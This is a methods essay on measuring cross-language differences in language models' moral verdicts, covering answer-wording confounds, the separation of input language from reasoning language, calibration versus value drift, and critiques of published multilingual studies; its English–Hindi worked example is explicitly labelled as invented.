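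A team can test the answer labels on questions where values should have little effect on the answer, such as "Amina keeps nine of every ten appointments. How well does 'reliable' describe her?" If the model chooses a higher label in Hindi than in English on many such questions, the labels are a likely cause of a similar shift on the value items. Native speakers who haven't seen the English version can also place each label on a line from 0 to 100.

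The instructions that accompany a scale can also affect the answers. The same study told models never to use certain words, including "cannot", "however" and "it", and to avoid negative sentences about the subject. But the scale's lowest label, "Does not describe me at all", is itself negative, so a model that followed the rule strictly would avoid it. How strictly a model followed the rule could depend on the translation. It is also unclear which word a ban on "it" should forbid in a language that usually omits the pronoun.

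Multilingual evidence suggests that the choice of questionnaire matters. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a test of 62 political statements, in English, Spanish and French. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five swapped order on a given axis when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, though some of those pairs had been close together. Translation errors hardly affected the ranking of models on exam questions, but rankings on opinion questions seem much less stable.

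Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with independent translations, paraphrases and a second political questionnaire. Differences between languages remained each time, so no single wording or translation explains them all. But the size of particular differences changed, and sometimes the direction did too. Someone who used only one version could report that a model moves left in Spanish when another version would show it moving right.

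A study by Weeber and colleagues found very few differences between five Western European languages on 239 statements from voting advice websites. However, the study included only the six of fifteen models that passed its robustness tests. Models whose answers stay the same when the wording changes may also answer more consistently across languages, so this screening could explain part of the agreement.

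### Forced choice and free text

People rarely ask chatbots for advice in the form of multiple-choice questions. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared multiple choice, rating scales and free text on the same questions. In one story, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing. When asked to choose who is bad at maths, a Mistral model picked the boy. When asked how far it agreed that the boy is bad at maths, it answered 2 out of 5. In free text, it replied that this isn't directly stated in the story.

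Across 360 such questions, this Mistral model showed the most gender bias of three models in multiple choice and the least in free text. Much of the drop came from answers that took no side. On rating scales, models often gave strong ratings both for and against a stereotype, and averaging these ratings made the models look neutral. The number of points on the scale affected the distribution of answers more than whether the scale ran from agreement to disagreement or the reverse.

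The study shows that multiple choice measures which way a model leans when it has to choose, while free text also measures whether the model would take a side at all. But it tested only three small models, in English, on questions about gender stereotypes, so it doesn't show how often free text would change a moral verdict in Hindi.

Larger models give more consistent judgments across formats, at least on moral dilemmas. Huang asked models in English to say in their own words what they would do, and judges from two model families found that 97.5% of the answers took a clear side. When both judges found a clear side, they always agreed on which side. The median correlation between these verdicts and the same model's ratings of the same actions was 0.87. In the multilingual study, the median correlation between profiles from free sentences and profiles from letter answers was 0.92.

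Free text loses more answers, however. Huang and colleagues could use 85% of the free sentences and 99% of the letters. With letters, 100 stories had a usable score for all eight models in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, but with free sentences only 46 did. On those 46 stories, a model's scores differed by 0.015 between languages, probably because they include few of the hard cases on which models hedge. Reporting only this figure would make the models look almost perfectly consistent. Studies therefore need to report separate rates of undecided answers and refusals for each language.

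### A balanced design

These habits are easiest to handle before the study starts, by asking each item in several versions:

1. **Write plain questions.** Native speakers write the question and instructions in each language and avoid negative questions.
2. **Ask both wordings.** Half of the prompts ask whether the act was wrong and half whether it was right. A second pair of terms, such as "oppose" and "support", helps to detect an answer word that is too harsh. When Huang and colleagues changed only the pair of terms, a model's letter profiles in the same language correlated at just 0.82.
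3. **Vary the order.** Two options need both orders. Unordered lists need every order or a full rotation, and ordered scales need both directions.
4. **Use two readouts.** One asks for a letter that stands for a full statement, and the other asks for a free sentence. Each uses both wordings.
5. **Check the sentence behind the token.** If the study scores a yes or no, the model should continue with a full sentence. A judge then reads the sentence without relying on its first word, and native speakers check a sample in every language, including replies where the word and the sentence conflict.

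Two wordings and two orders give four prompts per item that ask for a letter, and asking for a free sentence adds two more. Using two pairs of terms doubles the total to 12. With five answers to each prompt, 200 dilemmas in two languages require 24,000 answers. If this is too expensive, drawing fewer answers per prompt is better than dropping a wording, because extra answers to one wording only give a more precise estimate of that wording's bias.

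The team should first average the repeated answers within each version, then give every version equal weight. Otherwise, if refusals or unreadable replies are more common on one version, the other will dominate the average and the habit will no longer cancel. The team can then calculate s and b for each language and readout. Suppose a model calls acts wrong 12 percentage points more often in Hindi than in English when it answers with letters, and 10 points more often when it answers in free sentences. The answer format then probably doesn't explain the difference between languages. If the difference is 12 points with letters but 1 point with free sentences, the team should check whether the model hedges more in Hindi, and report both figures. The free-sentence figure matters more for a claim about what users are told.

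When existing data contain only one-word replies to negative questions, researchers can ask the model similar questions about facts, such as "Did Finn not return the wallet?" after a story that says he did. If the model replies "yes", it is using the word to affirm the positive statement. The factual question should use the same construction as the value question, because the meaning of "yes" varied so much between constructions. If the model's usage is inconsistent even on facts, researchers can't recover its verdicts from those replies and have to ask again.

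## Separating the language of the question from the language of reasoning

Most studies change the input language and the reasoning language together. Farid and colleagues, for example, told the model to think in the language of the item. If such a study finds that a model condemns the narrator in 45% of stories in English and 35% in Chinese, the Chinese translations may make the narrators sound more reasonable, or the model may think of different arguments when it reasons in Chinese. Adding more stories doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

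The effects of the question's language and the reasoning language can also cancel. If Chinese stories raise the share of harsh verdicts by 10 percentage points and Chinese reasoning lowers it by 10, the model looks as severe in Chinese as in the language it is being compared with.

### The two-by-two design

Li and colleagues varied the two languages separately. Besides the *matched* conditions, where the story and the reasoning are in the same language, they tested two *mismatched* ones: English stories with Chinese reasoning, and Chinese stories with English reasoning. Let Y(input, reasoning) be the share of harsh verdicts, which here means verdicts that the narrator acted wrongly. The effect of each language is the average size of the change when only that language changes:

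reasoning effect = ½ |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + ½ |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)|

input effect = ½ |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + ½ |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)|

The table shows the share of harsh verdicts that Ernie 4.5, a small model from the Chinese company Baidu, gave on stories from Reddit.

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning | Change with reasoning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% | −21.2 |
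| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% | −26.5 |
| Change with input language | +2.5 | −2.8 | |

The reasoning language had an average effect of about 24 points (21.2 and 26.5), and the input language about 2.7 points (2.5 and 2.8). Comparing only the matched conditions would have shown a drop of 24 points, but not that nearly all of it is associated with the reasoning language. The verdict on the paternity test also followed the reasoning language.

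Taking absolute values stops opposite changes from cancelling, but it can credit both languages with an effect that neither has. Some models may judge more harshly whenever they have to reason in a different language from the story's. Call this mismatch effect m, and the true effect of Chinese reasoning r. On English stories, switching to Chinese reasoning creates a mismatch, so the rate changes by r + m. On Chinese stories the same switch removes a mismatch, so the rate changes by r − m. The formula then gives

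(|r + m| + |r − m|) / 2

which equals the larger of |r| and |m|. If neither language has any effect of its own but m is 8 points, the formula reports a reasoning effect of 8 points and an input effect of 8 points. Averaging the changes with their signs removes m, so a study should report signed effects too.

Testing every combination of question language and reasoning language takes n² conditions for n languages. Li and colleagues say that 3n − 2 are enough, which for eight languages means 22 conditions instead of 64.

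### What the study found

Li and colleagues used two sets of stories. One is 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they behaved badly. The other, CMoral, is 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese multiple-choice test, rewritten as first-person stories. Human judgments were harsh for 53.6% of the Reddit stories and 50% of the CMoral ones. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) had already found, in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, that translating 847 posts from the Reddit forum changed the verdicts of five models.

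DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit stories into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the CMoral stories into English. To check the translations, Li and colleagues measured embedding similarity, which averaged 0.71 and 0.79. They also had language models rate the moral considerations in both versions of each story, and the ratings correlated above 0.8. Two bilingual authors checked a sample.

The study began with 13 models, all released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini would not reason in Chinese, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick produced no separate reasoning, so only the other nine completed all four conditions. They judged each story once per condition at temperature 0, answering "Y" if the narrator had acted wrongly and "N" otherwise.

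In the matched conditions, the models were more lenient in Chinese than in English by 1.1 to 10.6 points (95% confidence interval). Changing only the reasoning language changed the share of harsh verdicts by 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and 6.9 on CMoral, compared with 3.5 and 3.3 points for changing only the input language.

The rates that Li and colleagues publish for each model don't reproduce these averages. Putting those rates into the formula gives 11.3 points for reasoning and 7.2 for input on the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 on CMoral. At least one row seems to contain a mistake. Apart from small differences due to missing replies, a rate can't change by more than the share of verdicts that flip. Ernie's row stays within this limit, but on the Reddit stories Grok 4's rate changes by more than 19 points with the reasoning language, although only 12% of its verdicts flip.

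Reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations, but the ratio of two to one is unreliable. The signed averages, calculated from the published rates, are clearer. Reasoning in Chinese made the models more lenient by about 6 points on the Reddit stories and 4 on CMoral. Presenting the stories in Chinese changed the average by only about 1 point, towards leniency on the Reddit stories and severity on CMoral. In a regression on all the individual verdicts, the reasoning language had a clear effect in both sets (p < 0.001) and the input language did not (p = 0.85 and 0.36).

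### Flips that cancel

Counting how many individual verdicts change gives a different picture. The table compares both measures, averaged over the nine models.

| Stories | Language that changes | Verdicts that flip | Change in the share of harsh verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reasoning | 17.8% | 7.2 points |
| Reddit | Input | 18.3% | 3.5 points |
| CMoral | Reasoning | 13.1% | 6.9 points |
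| CMoral | Input | 16.1% | 3.3 points |

By this count, the input language and the reasoning language matter about equally on the Reddit stories, but the input language matters more on CMoral. On CMoral, changing Grok 4's reasoning language flipped 56% as many verdicts as changing the input language.

These results are consistent because flips in opposite directions cancel in the average. Li and colleagues counted the flips in each direction between English and Chinese reasoning, using 13,017 pairs of verdicts from eight models on the Reddit stories. The verdict was harsh with English reasoning and lenient with Chinese in 1,710 pairs, and the reverse in 808. Together these give a flip rate of 19.3%, but the average changes only by their difference, 6.9 percentage points.

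Flips caused by the input language are more evenly split between the two directions than those caused by the reasoning language. Changing the language of the Reddit stories flipped 28% of Ernie's verdicts but changed its overall rate by less than 3 points, because about 15 verdicts in every hundred flipped one way and 13 the other. The reasoning language therefore matters more for a model's average severity, but the two languages matter about equally for whether an individual verdict changes.

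Translation noise could produce such two-way flips, because changing the input language replaces an original story with a translation, which may make one narrator sound callous and another considerate. Changing the reasoning language leaves the story's text unchanged, so translation noise affects only the input flips. If every input flip on the Reddit stories were equally likely to go in either direction, the average would still change by about 1.2 points, a third of the reported 3.5.

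*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect. It tested 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum without changing the language. Small surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and 4% to 13% of repeated runs gave a different verdict. Retelling a story from another point of view, with the same content, flipped 24.3%. Noise explains less than half of the 18.3% if translation disturbs a story no more than a surface edit does, but it could explain all of it if translation also changes how the narrator comes across.

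Such changes may come from shifts in formality, if flippant Reddit posts become more polite in Chinese and CMoral's dilemmas become more casual in English. Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may remain.

Their translation checks don't rule out noise in both directions. They report that translation changed the average moral ratings by less than 0.025 standard deviations, but the average would also stay the same if translation made half the narrators sound better and half sound equally worse.

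In the replication with Google Translate, the shift between the matched conditions remained but was only about half as large, so the wording of DeepSeek's translations can't be the whole explanation. The reasoning languages were the same in both runs, so the drop came from changing the translator, and it was about as large as the shift that remained.

Li and colleagues also found that stories whose verdicts flip with the input language tend to have verdicts that flip with the reasoning language too. From the overall flip rates, they estimate the overlap at 50% of unstable Reddit stories and 41% of unstable CMoral stories. One would expect this if the models were nearly undecided on these stories, since almost any change could then flip the verdict.

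The study has no same-language baseline to test this. A team could measure one for the input language by paraphrasing the English stories and keeping the reasoning in English. It could measure one for the reasoning language by rewording the English instruction.

### What else changes with the reasoning language

Models did not always reason in the language they were told to use. When told to reason in Chinese about English stories, they did so at least 98% of the time. When told to reason in English about Chinese stories, six of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 did so only about three quarters of the time. Ernie's rate was 37% on the Reddit stories and 0% on CMoral.

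Whether models comply with an instruction to reason in a particular language evidently depends on the task. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), models always complied when told to reason in English. Researchers therefore have to measure compliance on their own test items, in every condition.

A model that ignores the instruction about which language to reason in uses the same language in both conditions, which should reduce the measured effect of reasoning language. Yet this effect was larger in the three models that often ignored the instruction (10.7 points) than in the other six (5.2 points). The effect of input language was similar in the two groups, at 3.1 and 3.5 points. Li and colleagues cite the six compliant models as evidence that uneven compliance didn't create the result. That seems right, but in those six models the effect of reasoning language is only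 about one and a half times the effect of input language.

Ernie's results on CMoral are harder to explain by reasoning language. On the Chinese stories, it gave harsh verdicts 43.6% of the time when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese, a difference of 12 points, even though it never followed the instruction to reason in English. On the English stories, the difference was 16 points.

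The most likely explanation is that the instruction described a person as well as setting a language. It told the model "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or the English equivalent, and the model may give the verdicts it associates with such a person. The instruction also set the language of the final output, so Ernie's explanations may have changed language even though its reasoning didn't.

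Li and colleagues tested the persona explanation with three models and 30 stories. They compared the English prompt with the usual Chinese one and with a prompt that told the model to answer in Chinese but apply the same ethical principles as in English.

| Model | Verdicts that flip with the native-speaker prompt | Verdicts that flip with the same-principles prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 50.0% | 36.7% |
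| Qwen3-235B | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 7.7% |

Flips became less common but didn't disappear. With so few stories, the reductions amount to about four verdicts for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude. The new prompt also removed the persona and added a request for consistency, so it's unclear which change mattered. A better test would vary the persona and the reasoning language separately, for example by telling a "native Chinese speaker" to reason in English. Studies that don't need a persona can ask the model to write its reasoning in Chinese.

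Li and colleagues also argue that verdicts flip with the story's language even when the reasoning language stays the same. This shows that the input language matters, but not whether the reasoning effect comes from a persona.

The amount of reasoning may also differ between languages. Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as English reasoning, and Li and colleagues suggest that less thorough reasoning could make a model more lenient. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), models put more weight on self-enhancement and conservation when they reasoned before answering than when they answered directly, so reasoning can change the values a model expresses. That comparison doesn't show whether the length of the reasoning matters.

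The fourfold difference is counted in characters, so it is a poor measure of how much the model reasoned. "The parents refuse to help" has 26 characters, counting spaces, and the Chinese equivalent 父母拒绝帮忙 has six, so reasoning with the same content could be about a quarter as long in Chinese. Comparing the lengths of the translated stories is a simple way to check whether this explains the difference. If the Chinese stories are also about a quarter as long as the English ones, the models probably reasoned equally thoroughly in both languages. If they are half as long, the Chinese reasoning contains only about half as much content as the English.

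The quality of the reasoning may also depend on its language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, found that even the most advanced models they tested often reverted to English or reasoned in fragments when asked to think in another language. Prompts that made models keep to the user's language lowered accuracy. This is more of a concern for a study that asks for reasoning in Swahili than for one that asks for it in Chinese, which is a well-supported language.

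Moving finished reasoning into another prompt helps separate the effect of its content from the effect of its language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) did this with maths problems. Inserting reasoning from languages with little training data lowered accuracy on questions in well-supported languages, and the reverse swap could raise it. For moral items, a team could translate a model's Chinese reasoning into English, insert it after the English story and ask for the verdict. If the verdict stays lenient, the arguments probably matter more than the language they are in.

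Even if the effect of reasoning language were well established, it would not have to be a defect. Li and colleagues compare it with the *foreign-language effect* in people, who tend to make more utilitarian choices about moral dilemmas in a foreign language than in their native one. Agarwal and colleagues give the usual explanation that a foreign language weakens people's emotional connection to the situation. They add that the effect shrinks as people become more proficient. The comparison doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because it is unclear which language would count as foreign for a model, and making utilitarian choices isn't the same as judging leniently.

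### Severity or priorities

Li and colleagues conclude that language changes how harshly models judge but not what they consider important. They call this *calibration drift*, as opposed to *value drift*, and base it on a logistic regression for each model and condition:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + Σ β_d · x_d

P is the probability of a harsh verdict. Each x_d is a rating from −2 to 2 of how much one consideration, such as care or loyalty, guides the narrator. Five language models supplied the ratings. There are seven considerations, because Li and colleagues separate authority within the family from authority in institutions. The intercept β₀ represents severity, and the weights β_d represent priorities.

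Ernie fits that description well. When it switches from English to Chinese reasoning on the English Reddit stories, the intercept β₀ falls from 0.218 to −0.729. For a story with all ratings at zero, this lowers the probability of a harsh verdict from 55% to 33%. The weight for care hardly changes, from −0.759 to −0.753. The average rank correlation of 0.88 measures how similar the order of the seven weights is between conditions.

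Part of that correlation comes from care, whose weight is close to −1 in most models and far from the published weights for purity and family authority. If care always ranked last and the other six were ordered at random, the correlation would still average 0.38. The observed 0.88 is well above this, so the rankings seem fairly stable. But rankings don't measure how much a weight changes. Grok's weight for purity, for example, went from −0.07 in the English matched condition to −0.32 in the Chinese one.

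Random errors in a consideration's ratings also pull its weight towards zero in every condition. The five rater models agreed reasonably well about care (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about purity (0.44). The stable ranking may therefore partly reflect how reliably the raters could identify each consideration.

A lower intercept with the Chinese prompt could reflect either a more lenient standard or a stronger habit of answering "N". The models answered "Y" for a harsh verdict and "N" for a lenient one, and Li and colleagues never reversed the letters.

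Changed severity can't explain all the flips either. If Chinese reasoning just made a model more lenient, verdicts would flip only from harsh to lenient, but 808 of the 2,518 flips went from lenient to harsh. If those 808 are random, and random flips are equally common in both directions, about 1,616 flips are random and only the remaining 902, or 36%, reflect greater leniency. Some of the 1,616 could instead come from changed priorities whose effects roughly cancel on average.

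The input language appears to change a model's priorities more than the reasoning language does. On CMoral, the input language changed the weight for loyalty by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the reasoning language. In both sets of stories, it changed the weight for purity about twice as much as the reasoning language did. Translations that alter a story's tone could also produce these differences, so they aren't clear evidence of value drift.

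Li and colleagues also present cases in which the model seems to apply different moral frameworks. In one, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a daughter outside his marriage. In English, the model condemns her for violating his privacy, while in Chinese it excuses her because she acted out of concern for truth and responsibility in the family. This looks like a change of priorities, which is hard to explain by calibration drift. But Li and colleagues chose these cases because the moral ratings had changed a lot, so they aren't typical. Both verdicts also come from the matched conditions, so we can't tell from them whether the story's language or the reasoning language caused the difference.

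## Combining the controls and auditing a published study

Researchers who compare a model's values across languages face all the confounds at once, and they have to plan for most of them before collecting any answers. For example, if they ask only "Was it wrong?", they can't work out afterwards what the model would have said to "Was it right?".

### A plan in order

1. State the claim. The team writes down which languages it will compare, whether the claim concerns the model's values or the verdicts users get, which language the model reasons in, and the smallest difference that would matter. An example is "With written reasoning switched off, the share of acts this model calls wrong differs by at least 5 percentage points between Hindi and English."
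2. Pilot the baseline. On about 30 dilemmas, the team collects repeated and reworded answers within each language. The pilot also shows how much the gap between languages varies from one dilemma to the next, which determines the size of the study. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference D, it needs about (2.8 × SD / D)² dilemmas, where SD is the standard deviation of the gap. With an SD of 0.25 and a D of 0.05, that makes 196.
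3. Prepare two translations and a native set. Two translators work independently, a bilingual reviewer checks both versions, and speakers of each language write further stories from shared briefs.
4. Add comprehension questions about the facts that the verdict depends on, and ask them in separate sessions.
5. Balance the formats, with both wordings of the question and both orders of the options.
6. Fix exclusions in advance. Before anyone sees a verdict, the team decides how to treat refusals and unreadable replies, and how many factual questions the model must get right.
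7. Estimate. The team calculates the difference between the languages for each dilemma and then averages the differences. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such paired differences over a comparison of total scores, because they cancel out whatever is peculiar to each item.

### An invented English–Hindi study

The numbers in this example are invented. A team gives one model 200 dilemmas, of which 60 are about duties to parents and in-laws and 140 are about other matters, such as money and neighbours. Each dilemma has one English text and two Hindi translations. The team asks about each text in both wordings and both option orders, five times per combination, which gives 20 answers per dilemma in English and 40 in Hindi, or 12,000 in total.

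The table shows how much more often the model calls an act wrong in Hindi than in English, in percentage points. The first estimate uses a small part of the data, and each of the next four rows adds a control.

| Answers used | Hindi minus English | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per language, one translation, "Was it wrong?" | +14 | 6 to 22 |
| Ten answers per language | +13 | 9 to 17 |
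| Both translations | +10 | 6 to 14 |
| Both wordings of the question | +6 | 3 to 9 |
| Only dilemmas the model understood, weighted to the original mix | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Separate native set, 50 briefs | +7 | −2 to 16 |

With one answer per language, the verdicts differ on 68 of the 200 dilemmas, a flip rate of 34%. The model is harsher in Hindi on 48 of them and milder on 20, which gives the 14-point difference. Two answers in the same language differ 26% of the time on average, so the flip rate is only 8 points above that baseline.

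Collecting ten answers halves the width of the interval but barely changes the estimate. Repetition reduces chance variation, but a bad translation has the same effect every time. Adding a second translation and a second wording changes the estimate more.

After both of these, the difference averages 6 points, but it is 20 points (14 to 26) on the family dilemmas and zero, give or take 4, on the others.

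Excluding the dilemmas the model misread then raises the estimate. The model passed the comprehension questions for every dilemma in English, but in Hindi it passed them for only 42 of the 60 family dilemmas and 132 of the other 140. The difference between languages is 26 points on the 42 family dilemmas it understood and 6 points on the 18 it misread, so poor comprehension was masking part of the effect. Weighting the family dilemmas at their original 30% share gives an overall difference of 0.3 × 26, or about 8 points. This assumes the difference on the 18 misread dilemmas would also have been 26 points if the model had understood them. If it would have judged those 18 identically in both languages, the overall difference would be 5.5 points. The interval in the table doesn't include this uncertainty.

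The native set is too small to confirm the result on its own. But the difference on its 15 family briefs is 24 points (7 to 41), so the family effect also appears in stories that were never translated. The team can reasonably claim that the model judges failures of family duty more harshly in Hindi, but not that it is stricter in Hindi in general.

### Confounds that interact

In the invented study, measuring each confound separately and subtracting them all from the raw difference would erase a real difference. The table shows the Hindi–English difference for each combination of translation and wording.

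| | "Was it wrong?" only | Both wordings |
|---|---|---|
| First translation | +13 | +6 |
| Second translation | +7 | +6 |

Changing the translation alone reduces the 13-point gap by 6 points, and balancing the wording alone reduces it by 7. Using both controls still leaves a gap of 6 points, rather than the zero expected from subtracting both reductions, because they remove the same error. The first translator had turned "Was it wrong?" into "Wasn't it wrong?", which encourages people to answer yes. A better translation corrects this. Asking "Wasn't it right?" as well also corrects it, because the extra yeses to the two questions cancel out.

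Real interactions can be even larger. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compared the length of texts that five models wrote in English and Norwegian. After an English prompt, Norwegian responses were about 224 words shorter than English ones. English responses were about 160 words shorter after a Norwegian prompt than after an English one. If the two effects added, a Norwegian response to a Norwegian prompt would be 384 words shorter than an English response to an English prompt. In the study's regression, the gap was only 83 words, because after a Norwegian prompt, Norwegian responses were longer than English ones. Subtraction fails in the same way when the measurements are of values rather than word counts.

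The safest solution is a crossed design, in which every dilemma appears in every combination of conditions. It requires more answers than testing one change at a time, especially to measure interactions. With equal numbers of independent answers in four cells, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of an average effect, so measuring the interaction equally precisely takes four times as many answers.

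A *mixed-effects model* analyses such data in one step. It combines effects shared by all dilemmas with separate terms for each dilemma. For the invented study it could be

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁H + β₂K + β₃HK + uᵢ + vᵢH + wₜ

P is the probability of the verdict "wrong". H is 1 for Hindi and 0 for English, and K is ½ when the question names "wrong" and −½ when it names "right". The coefficient β₁ is then the effect of Hindi averaged over both wordings, and β₃ is how much the wording's effect differs between the languages. Each dilemma i has its own starting point uᵢ and its own response to Hindi vᵢ, and each translated text t has its own effect wₜ. The regression estimates how much the u, v and w terms vary. The team would add an interaction between translation and wording to capture the first translator's mistake.

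The separate terms matter most for estimating uncertainty. Intervals become too narrow if the regression treats related answers as independent, so *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of multilingual knowledge, uses terms for items, languages and model families. In the invented study, treating the 12,000 answers as independent would give an interval of about 4 to 8 points instead of the correct 3 to 9. If several dilemmas come from the same brief, the regression needs terms for both the brief and the dilemma, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains.

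A study of several models also needs to estimate the language effect separately for each model, because opposite shifts cancel out when averaged. If one model is 10 points harsher in Hindi and another is 10 points milder, the average effect is zero.

A regression can't separate effects that always occur together. If each dilemma has only one Hindi translation, it can't separate the effect of Hindi on answers to that dilemma (vᵢ) from the effect of that translation's peculiarities (wₜ). Similarly, *DEPART* (2026) omits the three-way interaction of model, test and language because it has only one score for each combination, so the interaction can't be distinguished from noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) points out that the residual of a regression with only main effects includes interactions as well as noise, so it can't serve as a same-language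 baseline.

A mixed-effects model can also test an explanation for differences between languages. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) measures how much each model's results on maths problems vary between languages, then adds features of the languages and checks how much that variation shrinks. A team studying values could add comprehension scores and check whether the variation in vᵢ shrinks. But if every Hindi prompt uses too harsh a word for "wrong", the regression will count the word's whole effect as an effect of Hindi.

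### How careful filtering can delete the finding

Excluding doubtful items feels rigorous, and each exclusion may look harmless. Say the team in the invented study keeps only dilemmas that pass four checks:

- the model answers the factual questions correctly;
- both translations get the same verdict;
- both wordings get the same verdict;
- the Hindi text is close to the English in embedding similarity.

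Each check removes about 12% of the dilemmas overall, but 30% of the family dilemmas and only 5% of the others. If the checks are independent, 14 of the 60 family dilemmas pass every check, along with 114 of the other 140. The average difference falls from 8 points to 3, with an interval from −1 to 7. The team reports no reliable difference, even though the model still judges the remaining family dilemmas 26 points more harshly in Hindi.

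Such an imbalance is likely. Stories about in-laws depend on kinship terms and obligations that are hard to translate, so they fail the checks on the text. Dilemmas on which a model is nearly undecided fail the checks on stability, yet these are the dilemmas where even a modest difference in values can change the verdict.

Repairing an item is better than dropping it. A native speaker can rewrite a confusing Hindi sentence, and averaging over both wordings makes the wording check unnecessary. If some items still fail, the team should publish the pass rate for each topic and give the estimate with and without those items. An exclusion rule should never depend on whether the English and Hindi verdicts agree, since that is what the study is trying to measure.

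### A plan for a small budget

A team with one bilingual colleague and little money should narrow its claim before weakening the controls. For example, it could compare one model in two languages, using 40 dilemmas on the topic where it expects a difference and 40 on other topics.

A language model translates all 80 dilemmas, and the bilingual colleague corrects the result. Someone else makes a second translation of 20 randomly chosen dilemmas. The design keeps both wordings and both option orders, with three answers to each prompt, for a total of 1,920 answers in the main comparison and 240 for the second translations. Two factual questions per dilemma are enough if they cover the details most likely to change the verdict. Five native stories on the main topic may reveal that the translated stories sound foreign, though they are too few to give a usable average.

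With one translation, the gap might vary across dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of 9 percentage points, or of 13 points on the main topic alone. It couldn't support a claim about any single dilemma. If even this is too expensive, the team should collect fewer answers per prompt and keep both wordings and the human check.

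### The case made by Farid and colleagues

Farid and colleagues argue that neither translation nor the original language of the labels can fully explain why models do worse outside English. The current version of their study covers 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They machine-translated three of the four datasets, MoralExceptQA and ETHICS from English and CMoralEval from Chinese. In the fourth, UniMoral, speakers of each language chose between two actions in each of 194 dilemmas.

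This design is better than most. If English led because of translation damage or English labels, it should fall behind Chinese on items originally written in Chinese, but it still leads on those items, with an average published score of 0.52 against 0.46. If the labels were the problem, the gaps should shrink when local speakers supply them. On UniMoral, which local speakers labelled, the average is 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

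The scores also support an argument that Farid and colleagues don't make. All 13 models had the same Hindi texts and labels, yet their scores range from 0.13 to 0.79. A poor translation or odd labels could hardly produce that range unless the models also differed. So the conclusion that translation and label origin don't fully explain the gap is probably right, but it doesn't follow that the rest of the gap comes from moral judgment.

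The Chinese comparison is also less secure than it looks, because English leads only when the four Gemma models are included. Without them, the average is 0.48 in Chinese and 0.44 in English. Most scores on those items are close to 0.5, roughly what guessing would give if both labels are equally common.

### What the native comparison leaves open

UniMoral's dilemmas are machine translations from English, though Farid and colleagues treat them as native to each language. Only the judgments are native. Kumar and Jurgens translated the dilemmas with SeamlessM4T, the same family of translation programs that Farid and colleagues used for the other collections, so UniMoral and those collections could contain the same kinds of errors. UniMoral also differs from ETHICS in its dilemmas and its task, which is choosing between two actions instead of judging one, so a gap on UniMoral doesn't measure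 how large the gap on ETHICS would be without translation.

The Hindi scores look strange. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.79 in Hindi and 0.77 in English, and Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.70 and 0.72. The other 11 models score between 0.13 and 0.35 in Hindi, with an average of 0.24. These are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the two possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is. If both are equally common, guessing at random gives about 0.5, and always giving the same answer gives 0.33. Most of the 11 models therefore score worse than a model that ignores the question.

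Unusual values would produce a score of 0.13 only if the model nearly always chose the action that Hindi speakers rejected. Unreadable replies are a much simpler explanation. The prompts require JSON, a strict data format, with three fields for the reasoning, the verdict and a summary. If only 10% of a model's replies are readable, 75% of those match the label and unreadable replies count as errors, the score is 0.14. If 20% are readable, the score is 0.25.

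The current version doesn't say how it scores unreadable replies, though one of its examples includes a Hindi reply with no readable verdict. An earlier version scored only complete replies and reported that models often failed to follow the format in Hindi and Urdu. If the current scores also leave out unreadable replies, a score of 0.13 would suggest that someone reversed the labels.

Results from the other collections are also consistent with a formatting problem. In Hindi, Qwen3.5 27B scores 0.93 on the justice items in ETHICS and 0.13 on the duty items. OLMo 2 32B, trained mostly on English, scores 0.90 on the same duty items. Reading ability or moral outlook is unlikely to produce this pattern. The study used 48 prompt templates, one for each combination of dataset and language, and a fault in one template could affect some models much more than others.

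Kumar and Jurgens had already tested three small models on UniMoral with a simpler format, a single sentence naming action a or b. The models' scores average 0.58 in English and 0.52 in Hindi, and no Hindi score is below 0.44. The models had to predict one person's choice from information about that person, a harder task that keeps scores near chance and narrows any gap between the languages. Even so, most of the Hindi collapse does not appear in these results.

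Weak comprehension could explain part of the gap, and Farid and colleagues didn't use factual questions to test for it. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model evidently understood the Hindi dilemmas well enough to match most of the labels. Qwen3.5 27B is newer and larger and has documented support for Hindi, so it is unlikely to have understood far less.

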